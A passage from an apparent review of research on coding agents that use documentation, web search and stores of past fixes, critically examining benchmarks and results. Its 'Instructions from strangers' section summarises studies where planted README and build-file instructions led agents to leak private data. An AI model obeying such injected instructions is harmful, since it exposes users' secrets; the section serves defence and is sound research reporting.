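The repair loop helped every model, and it helped most where retrieval helped least. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 27 points from the loop and 3.5 from retrieval, while GPT-4o gained 8 from the loop and 14.5 from retrieval. A model that can tell from an error message which library is missing has less need for a page that lists the libraries. All six models are now old, and on ordinary projects a current model would probably gain about as little from retrieval as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. It could still gain a lot on a project with requirements that don't show up in error messages.

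### Why Qwen3 Coder did worse

Qwen3 Coder compiled about 34 fewer projects with retrieval than without it. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' description of their system's performance as "model-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't depend on a particular model.

According to the appendix, Qwen3 Coder found the right documentation page in 72.8% of cases, as often as o3-mini, which gained 15 points. This doesn't support the idea that Qwen3 Coder is bad at navigating prose documentation because it specialises in programming.

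The problem seems to have arisen later. With retrieval, Qwen3 Coder scored 34.2%, about the same as its 35.8% in a single attempt, as if it had lost the benefit of the repair loop. The share of projects that produced any compiled file fell by about two-fifths, from 84.5% to 48.3%, and strict successes fell by about the same proportion. So projects that produced a compiled file were about as likely as before to be strict successes.

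One would expect this if many runs stopped early regardless of how hard the project was. The model might have declared the job finished too soon, or written its commands in a form that the other agent couldn't run. It might also have followed the retrieved instructions too literally, for example by continuing to request a package that Ubuntu no longer offers. Someone could tell these causes apart by reading the logs of the failed runs, but not from the scores alone. Until someone has checked those logs and repeated the run, the 23-point loss is weak evidence that documentation misleads coding models.

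### How builds fail

Zhang and colleagues went through the builds by o3-mini with link-following. The most common problem, which affected 69 projects, was that the agent recognised an error, failed to fix it over many turns and gave up. (Only about 55 projects failed the strict test in the main results, so the 69 must include some that passed it or come from a different run.)

Some agents gave up when the fix was easy. For a project called optimal-transport, the agent ran CMake in the wrong folder and got an error that the folder didn't appear to contain CMake's configuration file, `CMakeLists.txt`, which was one level down in `src`. The agent could have found the file by listing the folder's contents, but it did too little troubleshooting. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues cite the same error message as one their design should handle well, because the model can see every folder it has visited.

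In another case, the agent needed to download additional parts of a project before compiling it. Git, the program that manages the code, blocked the download because the current user didn't own the folder. The agent's remaining commands ran anyway, and the last one failed with "No rule to make target 'install'". An agent that responds only to this final message won't fix the build, because the cause is several commands earlier. OSS-Build-Agent writes its commands in long sequences, so a single run can return both the original error and the later errors it caused.

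Missing version information causes a different kind of failure. Hu and colleagues found that some projects need particular versions of a library or compiler, and fail when the container has a different one. Instructions may name the library but omit the version because the current one worked when they were written. Years later, an agent can follow such a page exactly and still get an error, so finding the page more reliably wouldn't help. The agent would need the date of the instructions, or of the project's last successful build, to work out which versions the developers intended.

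Stopping early is easier to address. GPT-4o's three runs averaged 4.8, 6.9 and 8.4 repair attempts per project, and the runs with more attempts compiled more projects. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that persistence helps, but three runs are too few to establish it, and a proper test would set the number of attempts in advance. Starting again also helps. GPT-4o compiled 54.7% of projects in its first run and 65.5% in at least one of the three. However, a user would have to recognise which run had succeeded without the students' list of expected files.

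### Instructions from strangers

An agent that compiles unfamiliar software runs commands written by people it has no reason to trust. Anyone can publish a repository, and an attacker who gets a change accepted into a popular one can add a harmful step to its README or build files. Following links increases the risk, because the agent also takes instructions from pages outside the repository.

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, added harmful setup instructions to real README files. A commercially available agent followed them and leaked private data in up to 85% of trials. None of the 15 people in a related study noticed the harmful text. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, tampered with the build files and tests of 20 repositories, then asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, to install and build the projects. The attack succeeded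 in 24.9% of runs. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but didn't significantly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the harmful code had run.

Current models resist some cruder attacks. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 real attacks that gave AI agents orders through hidden text on GitHub. Four of the five models tested never obeyed, and the smallest obeyed in eight cases. But hidden orders are easier to recognise as an attack than a malicious setup command that looks like the legitimate ones.

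OSS-Build-Agent and CompileAgent both compile each project in a container, which protects the user's machine but not anything placed inside the container. Zhu and colleagues also ran their agents in containers, and the attacks succeeded by sending out a secret file stored there. Anyone using such an agent should therefore keep passwords and private files out of the container and limit its network access to the sites needed to download the software.

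## BeyondSWE: searching documentation and related projects while changing code

An agent compiling a project can often follow steps its developers have written down, but most changes to a program's code have no such instructions. The agent may instead need a migration guide, a scientific definition or another project's source code, and it has to work out how that material applies to the code it is changing. In *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested whether web search helps agents make such changes.

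### Four kinds of task

BeyondSWE is a benchmark of 500 tasks from 246 Python repositories.

| Kind | Tasks | Example | Text that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another project's code | 200 | Make a web server obey its `host` setting | Linked issues, pull requests and code |
| Scientific software | 72 | Add a faster way to factor sparse matrices to the optimisation library CVXPY | Definitions, formulas, papers |
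| Migration | 178 | Make a project work with version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library | Migration guides, release notes |
| Building from a specification | 50 | Write a program that converts documents to the text format Markdown | The specification, which the agent already has |

The first three kinds of task come from merged pull requests and are scored by resolved rate. The original fixes changed about 210 lines on average, compared with 12 in SWE-bench Verified. For the fourth kind, the agent starts with an empty folder, and the score is the average share of tests that its program passes.

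Three specialists had to agree that each scientific task needed knowledge of the field and that the fix wasn't obvious from the error message alone. The evidence that the first kind of task needs outside text is weaker, since the researchers found candidates by looking for pull requests with links to other sites. The web-server issue links to a discussion in PyVista, a graphics library, but it also specifies exactly how the setting should behave, so an agent could probably fix it without opening the link.

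BeyondSWE replaces the original issues with task descriptions that Gemini 3 Pro wrote from the pull requests, leaving out the solution. The model was instructed to make up a likely error message when the original description was vague. Searching for an invented message is unlikely to find anyone who had the same problem, so the benchmark may understate the value of searching for errors.

### One migration as a list of subtasks

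The OpenAI example comes from a Stanford project that sends requests to language models. The agent gets the old code on a machine that already has the new library. The way the code passes the arguments `model`, `engine` and `deployment_id` now causes errors for customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The code also guesses the type of model from its name, which fails when a customer chose a name without "gpt" or "instruct". The agent has to fix both problems without invalidating other users' saved responses.

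SearchSWE, the search-enabled agent that Chen and colleagues built, has instructions that divide such a job into phases. They forbid the easy way out, which is to reinstall the old library. Applied to this task, they would give a plan like this:

1. Read the issue and write searches for the library's migration guide and release notes.
2. Run the project's existing tests with the new version.
3. Find the code that calls the library, and look up whether each feature has gone or has a new name.
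4. Write a short script that reproduces the Azure error.
5. Change the code, keeping the saved responses valid.
6. Run the script and the tests again.

A migration guide can provide most of the information needed for step 3, but it won't cover how this project saves its responses. The agent has to learn that from the local code before step 5.

### SearchSWE and its blocklist

SearchSWE adds two tools to OpenHands, which already has a command line and a file editor. One searches Google. The other fetches a web page and has a model, DeepSeek-V3.2, summarise it for a stated purpose, so the agent reads a summary that may leave out details. The agent decides when to use these tools. With or without them, it can take up to 200 steps.

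The original fix is public for the first three kinds of task. Only the agent with search could find and copy it, so without a safeguard, a higher score for that agent might come from copying rather than from using documentation.

SearchSWE therefore uses a blocklist to remove search results and stop commands that point to the project's own repository on GitHub or GitLab. Chen and colleagues also erased all later changes from the agent's copy of the project. To score an attempt, they apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy and restore the original tests, in case the agent has edited them.

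The blocklist matches repository addresses, so it may miss some copies of a fix. A later release on a package site could contain the fix, and so could a Linux distribution's patch, like Debian's for Birdtray. The blocklist also hides the project's own issue tracker, which a developer would normally read. BeyondSWE therefore mostly tests the value of documentation and other projects, and searching could help more in ordinary use than it does in the benchmark.

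### Scores with and without search

Each cell gives the percentage without search, then with it. Losses are in bold.

| Model | Another project's code | Scientific software | Migration | Specification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | **41.5 → 41.1** | 31.9 → 39.4 | 41.8 → 44.1 | **52.0 → 50.7** | 41.8 → 43.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.0 → 36.2 | **23.6 → 22.2** | **34.3 → 33.9** | 53.9 → 55.9 | 36.2 → 37.1 |
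| GLM-4.7 | 40.2 → 45.4 | **36.1 → 32.4** | **39.9 → 39.8** | 48.4 → 49.4 | 41.2 → 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.0 → 39.5 | 30.6 → 31.9 | **36.5 → 34.1** | **55.0 → 53.6** | **40.0 → 39.8** |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 37.5 → 41.0 | 29.2 → 32.4 | 37.6 → 39.6 | **48.4 → 46.5** | 38.2 → 39.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 37.0 → 39.9 | 27.8 → 33.3 | **39.5 → 34.8** | **54.9 → 49.3** | **39.8 → 39.3** |
| Seed-Coder | **44.7 → 38.9** | **25.0 → 22.2** | **35.4 → 29.8** | 42.6 → 45.2 | **36.9 → 34.0** |
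| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | **19.2 → 17.5** | 5.6 → 17.1 | 15.4 → 16.3 | **1.9 → 1.4** | 10.5 → 13.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5 → 16.6 | 5.7 → 9.7 | 13.6 → 14.1 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 9.7 → 11.9 |

Search raised 20 of the 36 scores and lowered 16. Across all nine models, the average gain was 0.7 points.

Most of the individual changes could be due to chance. For two independent samples of 72 scientific tasks, the standard error of the difference is 7 to 8 points for most of these models. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.5 points on these tasks, solving 28 instead of 23. For the two larger kinds of task, the standard error is about 5 points for most models. Among the 27 comparisons that use the resolved rate, only Qwen3-Coder-Plus's gain on scientific software, from four tasks to 12, is more than twice its standard error. One such result in 27 could easily be due to chance too.

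Chen and colleagues report several patterns that the table doesn't clearly support. They write that search hurt most consistently when agents built a program from a specification. Five of the nine models did worse with search on these tasks, but five also did worse on migration, where the average loss was larger (0.8 points compared with 0.2). Chen and colleagues also write that models specialised in programming have the most trouble using search. This fits Seed-Coder, but Qwen3-Coder-Plus, also a programming model, had the largest average gain of the nine.

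The same caution applies to the paper's conclusion that the quality of searches matters more than their number. Gemini 3 Pro searched about once per task and gained 2 points on average, while DeepSeek-V3.2 searched four or five times per task and lost 0.2 points. The difference is small, and the two models differ in many other ways.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of access to search, because SearchSWE has its own instructions as well as extra tools, and instructions can change how an agent plans or tests its work. Separating the two effects would require running SearchSWE's instructions with search turned off.

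### How a search result leads to a wrong change

Chen and colleagues examined three failures in detail. In one, the agent was changing behave-django, a testing tool for programs built with the web framework Django. The project used Django 2.2 to 3.x, but the agent searched for changes in Django 5.2. It then rewrote a setup method to belong to a whole class of tests instead of each test. The older Django versions couldn't use the method in that form, so the tests crashed.

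Django 5.2 is a real release, although the paper describes it as a version the agent had hallucinated. One of the searches included a link to a particular change in Django's code, so the agent may have found accurate information about the wrong version. Under SearchSWE's instructions, the agent should have checked which version was installed before using anything from the web, but it didn't. This mismatch is probably common, since search engines tend to return documentation for the latest version while many projects stay on an older one.

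Another agent had to make validate-pyproject, which checks Python configuration files, work with repo-review, a tool that groups its checks into "families". The agent searched for "repo-review define checks fixtures families". The first result was the right documentation, but others were about architectural design software, legal software and a workforce programme in Maryland. The agent fell back on a standard way of registering a Python plug-in. This registered the plug-in twice, so a test that expected only one failed.

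Chen and colleagues attribute the agent's mistake to the irrelevant search results. But the agent also had the right page, and the mistake concerned how the new code interacted with the project's tests, so an agent without search might have made it too. Running the task again without search, or with only the first result, would help show whether the other pages did any harm.

The third agent was extending Siphon, a library that downloads weather data, to request data from all stations at once. It correctly looked for the source code of the server that supplies the data. The search engine returned the server's help page instead, which explains that a request can contain "just a timestamp". The agent left the station out of its request and got the simple case working, but it didn't handle the server's empty responses, so a test failed.

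The help page was accurate and about the right service, but it left out a detail the change depended on. The blocklist covers only the project being changed, so the agent could still have tried to download the server's code. Chen and colleagues say models tend to settle for the first plausible result.

### Examples, signatures and source code

In BeyondSWE, an agent can fail to find the right text, misunderstand it or make an unrelated mistake in a long change. Smaller tasks make it easier to measure what each kind of text contributes. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested models on APIs (the functions and other components that a library offers to programs) that had appeared or changed since December 2023. They wrote short programs with the relevant code missing.

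The main test has 1,670 tasks in 20 Python libraries. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had failed each task three times without help. The researchers then gave it the correct text about the API (an oracle document).

| Text supplied | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Description of what it does | 3.2% |
| Name | 20.4% |
| Signature (name and parameters) | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
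| Signature and examples | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

Examples helped most, and the other five models in the study also did better with examples than with signatures. The very low score for descriptions is a little misleading because a description may not include the API's name. With only a description, the model's answers contained a call to the right API in 14% of tasks. When the model already had the signature, adding the description raised its score by 3.9 points.

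The examples also had the advantage that they often resembled the answer, because a language model wrote them from official documentation and then used them to help write the tasks. To check this, Liu and colleagues generated new examples for the 1,617 tasks where they could. The pass rate on those tasks fell from 67.8% to 61.0%, still well above the rates with signatures (44.5%) and source code (50.3%).

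Signatures matter much more when an existing API has changed, as in a migration. Adding the signature to the examples raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed APIs, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. On changed APIs, the pass rate was 8 points lower with the newly generated examples than with signatures alone. A signature lists every parameter, but an example may not use the one that changed.

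### When the model has to find the text

All of those scores come from tests in which the model received the right text. When a search program supplied the five best-matching passages instead, the pass rate with every kind of text available fell from 71.4% to 51.0%.

The search found at least one passage about the right API in 77.4% of tasks. In the rest, the model passed only 1.9%, compared with 60.1% when it had the correct text. Missed searches therefore account for about 13 of the 20 lost points:

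0.226 × (60.1 − 1.9) = 13.2 points

Even when the search succeeded, the model passed 65.3% of tasks instead of 74.7%, which accounts for the other 7 points. The passages may have contained only part of the necessary text, or the material about other APIs may have led the model to make errors. For this small model, better search alone would recover most of the loss, but perhaps not all.

Liu and colleagues also trained the model to use documentation. Most practice tasks included text about the right API and two others. On 348 tasks about APIs it hadn't trained on, the model's pass rate with the correct text rose from 71.3% to 85.3%. Without the text, it rose only from 0.3% to 1.7%, so the training mostly taught the model to use documentation, which it still needed for new APIs.

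An agent would probably gain less than this in ordinary work. The model is small and old, and the researchers kept only tasks that it failed without help and that a stronger model could solve with the text. A program also passes if it runs and uses the API correctly, even if its final output is wrong. Even so, the pass rate with all the text fell from 86.0% on easy tasks to 44.4% on hard ones, where the missing code was typically 15 lines long. BeyondSWE's changes are much longer, which leaves more room for mistakes that documentation about one function can't prevent.

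### Why naming the version doesn't help

One possible fix for the Django failure is to tell the model which version a project uses. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LibEvoBench* on 29 versions of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They took code from public repositories, removed one call to the library and asked 13 models to fill it in.

Adding a description of the missing function, without its name, improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library's version to that description did not improve accuracy further. The models seem to lack enough information about the differences between versions for the number to help. An agent probably needs to read the documentation for that version or inspect the installed library.

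Descriptions helped much more in LibEvoBench than the 3.2% in NovelAPIBench would suggest. The models already knew most of the functions in LibEvoBench, and a description helped them pick the right one. NovelAPIBench kept only tasks that the model had failed without help, often because it didn't know the API, and a description rarely included the name it needed.

Newer models have reduced the problem without removing it. Across the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on functions that stayed the same and 86.1% on those that changed, appeared or disappeared. When Cipollone and colleagues let three models reason at length before answering questions about PyTorch, the models' scores rose, but the gap still widened in newer PyTorch releases.

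The models answered in one step, without tools, so these results don't measure how a complete agent would do. Cipollone and colleagues argue that the results still matter for agents, because an agent looks something up only when it detects that it lacks information. A familiar function that still runs but is no longer the right choice produces no error, so the agent has no obvious reason to search.

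One solution is to look up the documentation every time. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, first checked 100 programs written by language models for fast-changing libraries such as LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. They found problems with imports, the lines that load a library's components, in 84 of the programs. The most common problem was importing a real component from the wrong place. For example, GPT-5.2 tried to import LangChain's PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders`, although the current version keeps it in `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

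The system identifies which libraries a task needs and retrieves their current documentation before writing any code. It then checks the program and sends errors back for correction. On 300 tasks with five models, it reduced library-related errors by 38.1% to 54.6% compared with simply asking the model for the program. Removing individual parts of the system showed that both the documentation and the checking contributed to this reduction.

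## MemGovern: repairing bugs with 135,000 summaries of past fixes

Documentation can show an agent how to call a library, but records of past fixes are more likely to explain how to track down a bug. OpenAgent searched a project's own issues for such records after something went wrong. *MemGovern* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) prepared them in advance, using a language model to condense about 150,000 fixes from many GitHub projects into short summaries called experience cards. It then gave a coding agent tools to search and read the cards.

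Raw records are hard to reuse. A typical thread mixes error messages with greetings, merge notices and details of one project's code, and two projects may describe the same fault in different words.

### From a bug report to a card

Wang and colleagues began with repositories that had more than 100 stars and ranked them with this formula:

**score = a × log(1 + stars) + b × log(1 + issues) + c × log(1 + pull requests)**

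The weights a, b and c set how much each count matters, though the paper doesn't give their values. The logarithms stop one very large count from dominating. With equal weights and natural logarithms, a project with 1,000 each of stars, issues and pull requests scores 20.7, while one with 100,000 stars but only 50 issues and 20 pull requests scores 18.5. The formula therefore favours projects where people regularly report and fix bugs over projects that are only popular.

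To check the formula, two engineers judged whether issues from the ten top-ranked repositories in a random sample of 100 could teach something reusable. They accepted 78% of the issues when the formula ranked the repositories. Ranking by the number of pull requests alone did almost as well, at 73%, while ranking by stars gave 61% and by number of issues 59%.

A record from a chosen repository had to pass four filters:

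- The issue has an explicit link to a merged change.
- A program can parse the patch.
- The record contains a diagnostic clue, such as a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to an error).
- At least a fifth of the discussion is technical.

GPT-5.1 then removed the chatter and duplicate logs and wrote a two-part card. The first part describes the symptoms, with a short problem summary and 10 to 18 search phrases taken from the issue. It leaves out the project's name so that the card can match similar bugs in other projects. The second part explains the repair. The example below is a card that an agent opened while fixing a number-formatting bug.

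| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | How the trigger led to the failure | The formatter doesn't check for numbers too small for the requested decimal places |
| Fix strategy | The approach in general terms | Set a threshold and return zero for anything below it |
| Patch digest | What changed and why, without raw code | `if abs(number) < cutoff: return "0." + "0"*decimals` |
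| Verification | How to confirm the fix | 1e-200 with two decimal places gives "0.00" |

The separation suits an agent, which starts with a bug's symptoms but not its cause. However, making the text general can remove details that a fix depends on. A card about Birdtray would be of little use if it included the advice to update an old setting but not the fact that CMake 4 rejects minimum versions below 3.5.

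A language model scored each card against a checklist and had the weak parts rewritten, up to three times. The scoring compared one text with another and didn't run any code. Removing duplicates left 135,000 cards, and Wang and colleagues report no human audit of them.

### From symptoms to a repair plan

The agent is SWE-agent with two extra tools. One takes a query and returns previews of the ten closest cards, and the other opens a card in full. To rank the cards, the search tool converts the query and each card's symptoms into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares them:

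**similarity = (query · symptoms) / (length of query × length of symptoms)**

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Texts with similar meanings should score highly even if they use different words. The agent reads the previews, then opens the promising cards or searches again with more details.

The number-formatting bug comes from Django, the web framework. A user asked for 1e-199 to two decimal places and got scientific notation instead of 0.00. The agent located the suspicious lines and searched for "django numberformat decimal_pos scientific notation cutoff". It opened three of the ten results. These suggested formatting the number with fixed precision, rounding it first, or returning zero below a threshold, and the agent chose the threshold.

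It still had to adapt the idea to Django's code. Wang and colleagues describe this step as extracting a cause, a change and a check from the cards. For this bug, that would give a plan like the following:

1. Reproduce the error with 1e-199 and two decimal places.
2. Find where the function converts a small number to text without checking its size.
3. Add a comparison with the smallest number that the requested decimal places can show, and use zero below that.
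4. Confirm that the result is 0.00, and that larger and negative numbers still come out correctly.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks that people checked and found suitable. The table gives resolved rates, then average tokens (pieces of text a model processes) and cost per task.

| Model | Without cards | With cards | Gain (points) | Tokens (millions) | Cost |
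|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 69.8% | +3.2 | 2.29 → 2.35 | $6.94 → $7.27 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 65.0% | 67.4% | +2.4 | 0.78 → 0.91 | $1.14 → $1.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.8% | 65.8% | +3.0 | 0.89 → 0.95 | $0.18 → $0.19 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 48.0% | 51.4% | +3.4 | 0.92 → 0.99 | $0.07 → $0.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.2% | 55.4% | +8.2 | 1.17 → 1.42 | $0.09 → $0.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 43.8% | 51.8% | +8.0 | 0.57 → 1.14 | $0.26 → $0.53 |
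| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 32.6% | +9.4 | 0.73 → 0.97 | $1.38 → $1.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 17.2% | +3.2 | 0.99 → 1.37 | $0.14 → $0.20 |

The eight gains average 5.1 points, but the paper's headline figure is 4.65. The paper's text refers to seven models, and the average without Qwen3-235B is 4.66. The headline figure therefore probably either predates that model's result or excludes it by mistake. The appendix also lists a ninth model, Gemini 3 Pro, without a score. Its gain would have to be about 1 point to bring the average close to 4.65.

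For two independent samples of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points for most of these models. The gains for GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 are at least 2.5 times that size. The other five gains could each be due to chance, but all eight scores would be unlikely to rise if the cards had no effect.

Wang and colleagues note that weaker models gained more, but GPT-4o mini, the weakest, gained only 3.2 points. It may have had trouble adapting a card to new code. GPT-4o's large gain may be partly due to a low starting point. Without cards, SWE-agent scored 23.2% with GPT-4o, while other systems in the paper's comparison scored 28.8% to 31.8% with the same model.

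With MemGovern, Claude 4 Sonnet used 3% more tokens, while Kimi-K2 used twice as many, so some of Kimi-K2's improvement could come from working longer on each task. The extra cost for Claude 4 Sonnet was about $10 for each of the 16 additional tasks it solved. These figures exclude the one-time cost of processing 150,000 records with GPT-5.1.

### More cards, better cards and fewer cards at a time

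Wang and colleagues tested stores containing 10% to 100% of the cards and found that success rose steadily with size. This is consistent with a larger store being more likely to contain a similar bug.

They also replaced the cards with the same number of raw pull requests and patches. The raw records helped some models but not consistently, while the cards gave larger gains across models. With raw records, the agent spent 35.4% of its steps running code, compared with 22.3% with cards and 19.6% with neither. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent checking noisy material.

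Their example of this is unconvincing. The task was to make Django's web responses handle a `memoryview`, a type of object that some databases return. The agent wrote an incomplete patch when given raw records and a correct one when given cards. But the card printed beside the correct patch is about sorting database results. Wang and colleagues quote the card as advising the agent to handle `memoryview` and `bytearray` objects, yet in the figure this advice appears only as a comment in the agent's own patch.

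The sorting card appears in another Django example, where its fit is also doubtful. It recommends adding a type check, but the agent *without* cards did that and got the fix wrong. The agent with the card instead extracted the name of the sorted field, which the card doesn't mention.

The clearest ablation compares ways of delivering the cards:

| Delivery | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | GPT-4o |
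|---|---|---|---|
| No cards | 62.8% | 48.0% | 23.2% |
| One search before starting, all results inserted | 64.4% | 46.8% | 31.2% |
| Agent decides when to search, all results inserted | 63.4% | 48.6% | 31.2% |
| Agent searches and chooses which cards to open | 65.8% | 51.4% | 32.6% |

Automatic insertion lowered Qwen3-Coder's score by 1.2 points, while letting the model choose which cards to read raised it by 3.4. Deciding when to search made little difference by itself, so most of the advantage seems to come from skipping irrelevant cards. In the formula from the Birdtray example, choosing reduces the harm from wrong text. For GPT-4o, automatic insertion raised the score by 8.0 points and choosing raised it by 9.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

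The data company Snowflake uses similar cards to review code in business projects. Its harness supplies the cards at set moments, rather than leaving agents to look for them, because agents are unpredictable about when they look.

### Could the answers have been among the cards?

Like SWE-bench's tasks, the cards come from merged changes linked to issues in popular projects, so the fixes for many of the test tasks would qualify for the store unless someone removed them. Neither the paper nor its appendix mentions excluding the tested repositories, the tasks' own fixes or later changes, and MemGovern reports no equivalent of BeyondSWE's blocklist.

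The examples add to the doubt. All three concern Django, which supplies 231 of the 500 tasks. The raw material in the `memoryview` example includes a Django pull request, so the raw version of the store contained at least some of Django's history. The cards might contain none of it, because Django tracks bugs on its own website and the filter requiring a linked issue could have removed its pull requests. SymPy and scikit-learn tasks wouldn't have that protection, because those projects use GitHub's issue tracker.

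The number-formatting card is harder to explain because its condition, `if abs(number) < cutoff:`, is identical to a line in Django's real fix. The three cards that the agent opened are labelled as coming from JavaScript, Ruby and PHP projects, yet all three contain Python code, so they can't be faithful summaries of those projects' patches. Wang and colleagues may have rewritten the cards to make the figure clearer, in which case the example is weak evidence of what the real store contains. It is also possible that one of the cards includes code from Django's own fix.

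Claude 4 Sonnet's gain of only 3.2 points doesn't rule out that the store contains many of the answers. Cards omit project names and most of the code, so an agent could miss a leaked fix or get only a hint from it. The experiment on store size doesn't rule out leakage either. A random tenth of the cards would contain about a tenth of any leaked fixes, so leakage would also make the score rise steadily with size.

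A clean test of whether fixes transfer between projects would need several changes:

- Remove all records from the tested repositories and their copies, along with any record elsewhere that discusses a test task's fix.
- For each task, hide every card based on a fix made after someone reported the issue.
- Use tasks newer than the training data of both the agent's model and GPT-5.1, which might use its memory of a famous fix when writing a card about a similar bug.
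- Give another group of agents the same tools but random cards, to separate the value of the content from the effect of extra steps.
- Repeat the runs, and publish which cards the agent opened for each task it newly solved.

Newer tasks are also important because models increasingly learn the tasks and solutions of SWE-bench Verified, published by OpenAI in August 2024, during training, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Such recall would make MemGovern look less useful than it is. OpenAI also examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Even a perfect card might not raise the score on those tasks.

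### Lessons from an agent's own attempts

*SWE-Exp* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds its store from an agent's successful and failed attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model records how the agent understood the problem when it succeeded, or where it went wrong when it failed. The model also sees the correct human patch, so the lessons don't come purely from the agent's own work. Other lessons describe what made a successful code change work, such as keeping input validation separate from choosing a default value.

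For a new issue, SWE-Exp finds ten past issues with similar types of error. A model picks the most useful one and rewrites its lesson to fit the new problem. One agent then plans each step and another carries it out. When it is time to change code, SWE-Exp adds further lessons to the instructions.

SWE-Exp extends SWE-Search, which explores several possible repairs and can go back to an earlier one. With DeepSeek-V3, the resolved rate rose from 35.4% to 42.0%. SWE-Exp without any stored lessons scored 37.8% (37.2% elsewhere in the paper), so the lessons account for 4 to 5 of the 6.6 points. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the rate rose from 70.8% to 73.0%, a gain of 11 tasks.

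Two SWE-Exp ablations support what Wang and colleagues found. When the system received a past issue and its human patch in raw form, it scored 36.0%, lower than with no past material. The score also fell as lessons were added, from 42.0% with one to 39.8% with two and 39.0% with four. Chen and colleagues saw the planning agent keep following a lesson even after it had explored enough of the code to make a better decision.

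Unlike Wang and colleagues' paper, MemGovern states a rule against leakage. For each task, it excludes lessons from later issues in the same repository. The agent can still use lessons from earlier issues there, as a developer could, and from later issues in other projects. The precaution is reasonable, but it doesn't test whether lessons work in a completely unfamiliar project.

A lesson about a whole issue may also be too broad, because two bugs with similar descriptions can need different reasoning to find the faulty code or test the repair. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* describes a system that stores and retrieves experience separately for each kind of subtask. Agents using the system scored an average of 4.7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than the same agents without memory.

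### Questioning the repository before the repair

An agent can get a similar improvement without any past fixes. *Know Before Fix* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that studies the repository before attempting a repair. One agent reads the issue and writes two questions. Two others explore the code separately, without changing it, and each answers one question with references to specific files and functions. The repair agent receives both answers before its first step.

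The questions decompose the investigation into parts, such as how a mechanism behaves, what rules an interface follows, where the relevant code is, or what an outside library or standard requires.

In one task, Sphinx, a documentation generator, displayed a parameter's type incorrectly when the type contained a space. An ordinary agent spent 117 steps editing files related to displaying types and never opened the file with the bug. The new system instead examined how Sphinx parses the type and found the faulty line in `docfields.py`. The repair took 52 steps.

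The next table compares each system with its own baseline on SWE-bench Verified.

| System | What it adds | Model | Baseline | With the addition | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | Cards from human fixes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6% | 69.8% | +3.2 |
| MemGovern | Cards from human fixes | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.8% | 65.8% | +3.0 |
| SWE-Exp | Lessons from past attempts, two agents | Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.8% | 73.0% | +2.2 |
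| SWE-Exp | Lessons from past attempts, two agents | DeepSeek-V3 | 35.4% | 42.0% | +6.6 |
| Know Before Fix | Answers about the repository | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4% | 70.8% | +4.4 |
| Know Before Fix | Answers about the repository | GPT-5-mini | 58.4% | 62.2% | +3.8 |

The baselines are too different to rank the three systems. With Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-Search alone scored higher than SWE-agent did with MemGovern's cards, so the choice of harness can matter as much as the added knowledge.

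Lin and colleagues also compare results task by task, which gives stronger evidence than two overall percentages. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the system solved 44 tasks that the baseline failed, and failed 22 that the baseline solved. If the questions had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. The average cost per task rose from $0.055 to $0.073.

The score depended on asking narrow questions. When a single agent instead explored the code and proposed a complete diagnosis and repair, the score was 66.0%, slightly below the baseline. Letting the first agent ask questions without the four categories gave 67.0%. Adding a third question lowered the score from 70.8% to 69.0%, and extra lessons had a similar effect in SWE-Exp.

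An earlier experiment may help explain why fixes from other projects add only a few points. For each of 116 tasks that an agent had failed, Lin and colleagues asked a model that could see the correct tests to write the most useful question. Only 3.4% of the questions concerned outside libraries or standards, while 70.7% concerned how the project's own code worked. The setup favoured questions about the project's code, because the answers could draw only on the files that the real fix changed. Even so, a card from another project can't describe the code that contains the fault, though it can suggest what kind of fault to look for.

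Accurate answers can still mislead an agent. Human reviewers checked 232 questions and answers and found that the code supported the main claims in 230. Yet in five of the 22 newly failed tasks, the answers led the repair agent towards a related but wrong part of the code, and only one of the ten answers in those tasks contained an unsupported claim.

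## AGENTS.md: standing instructions written for coding agents

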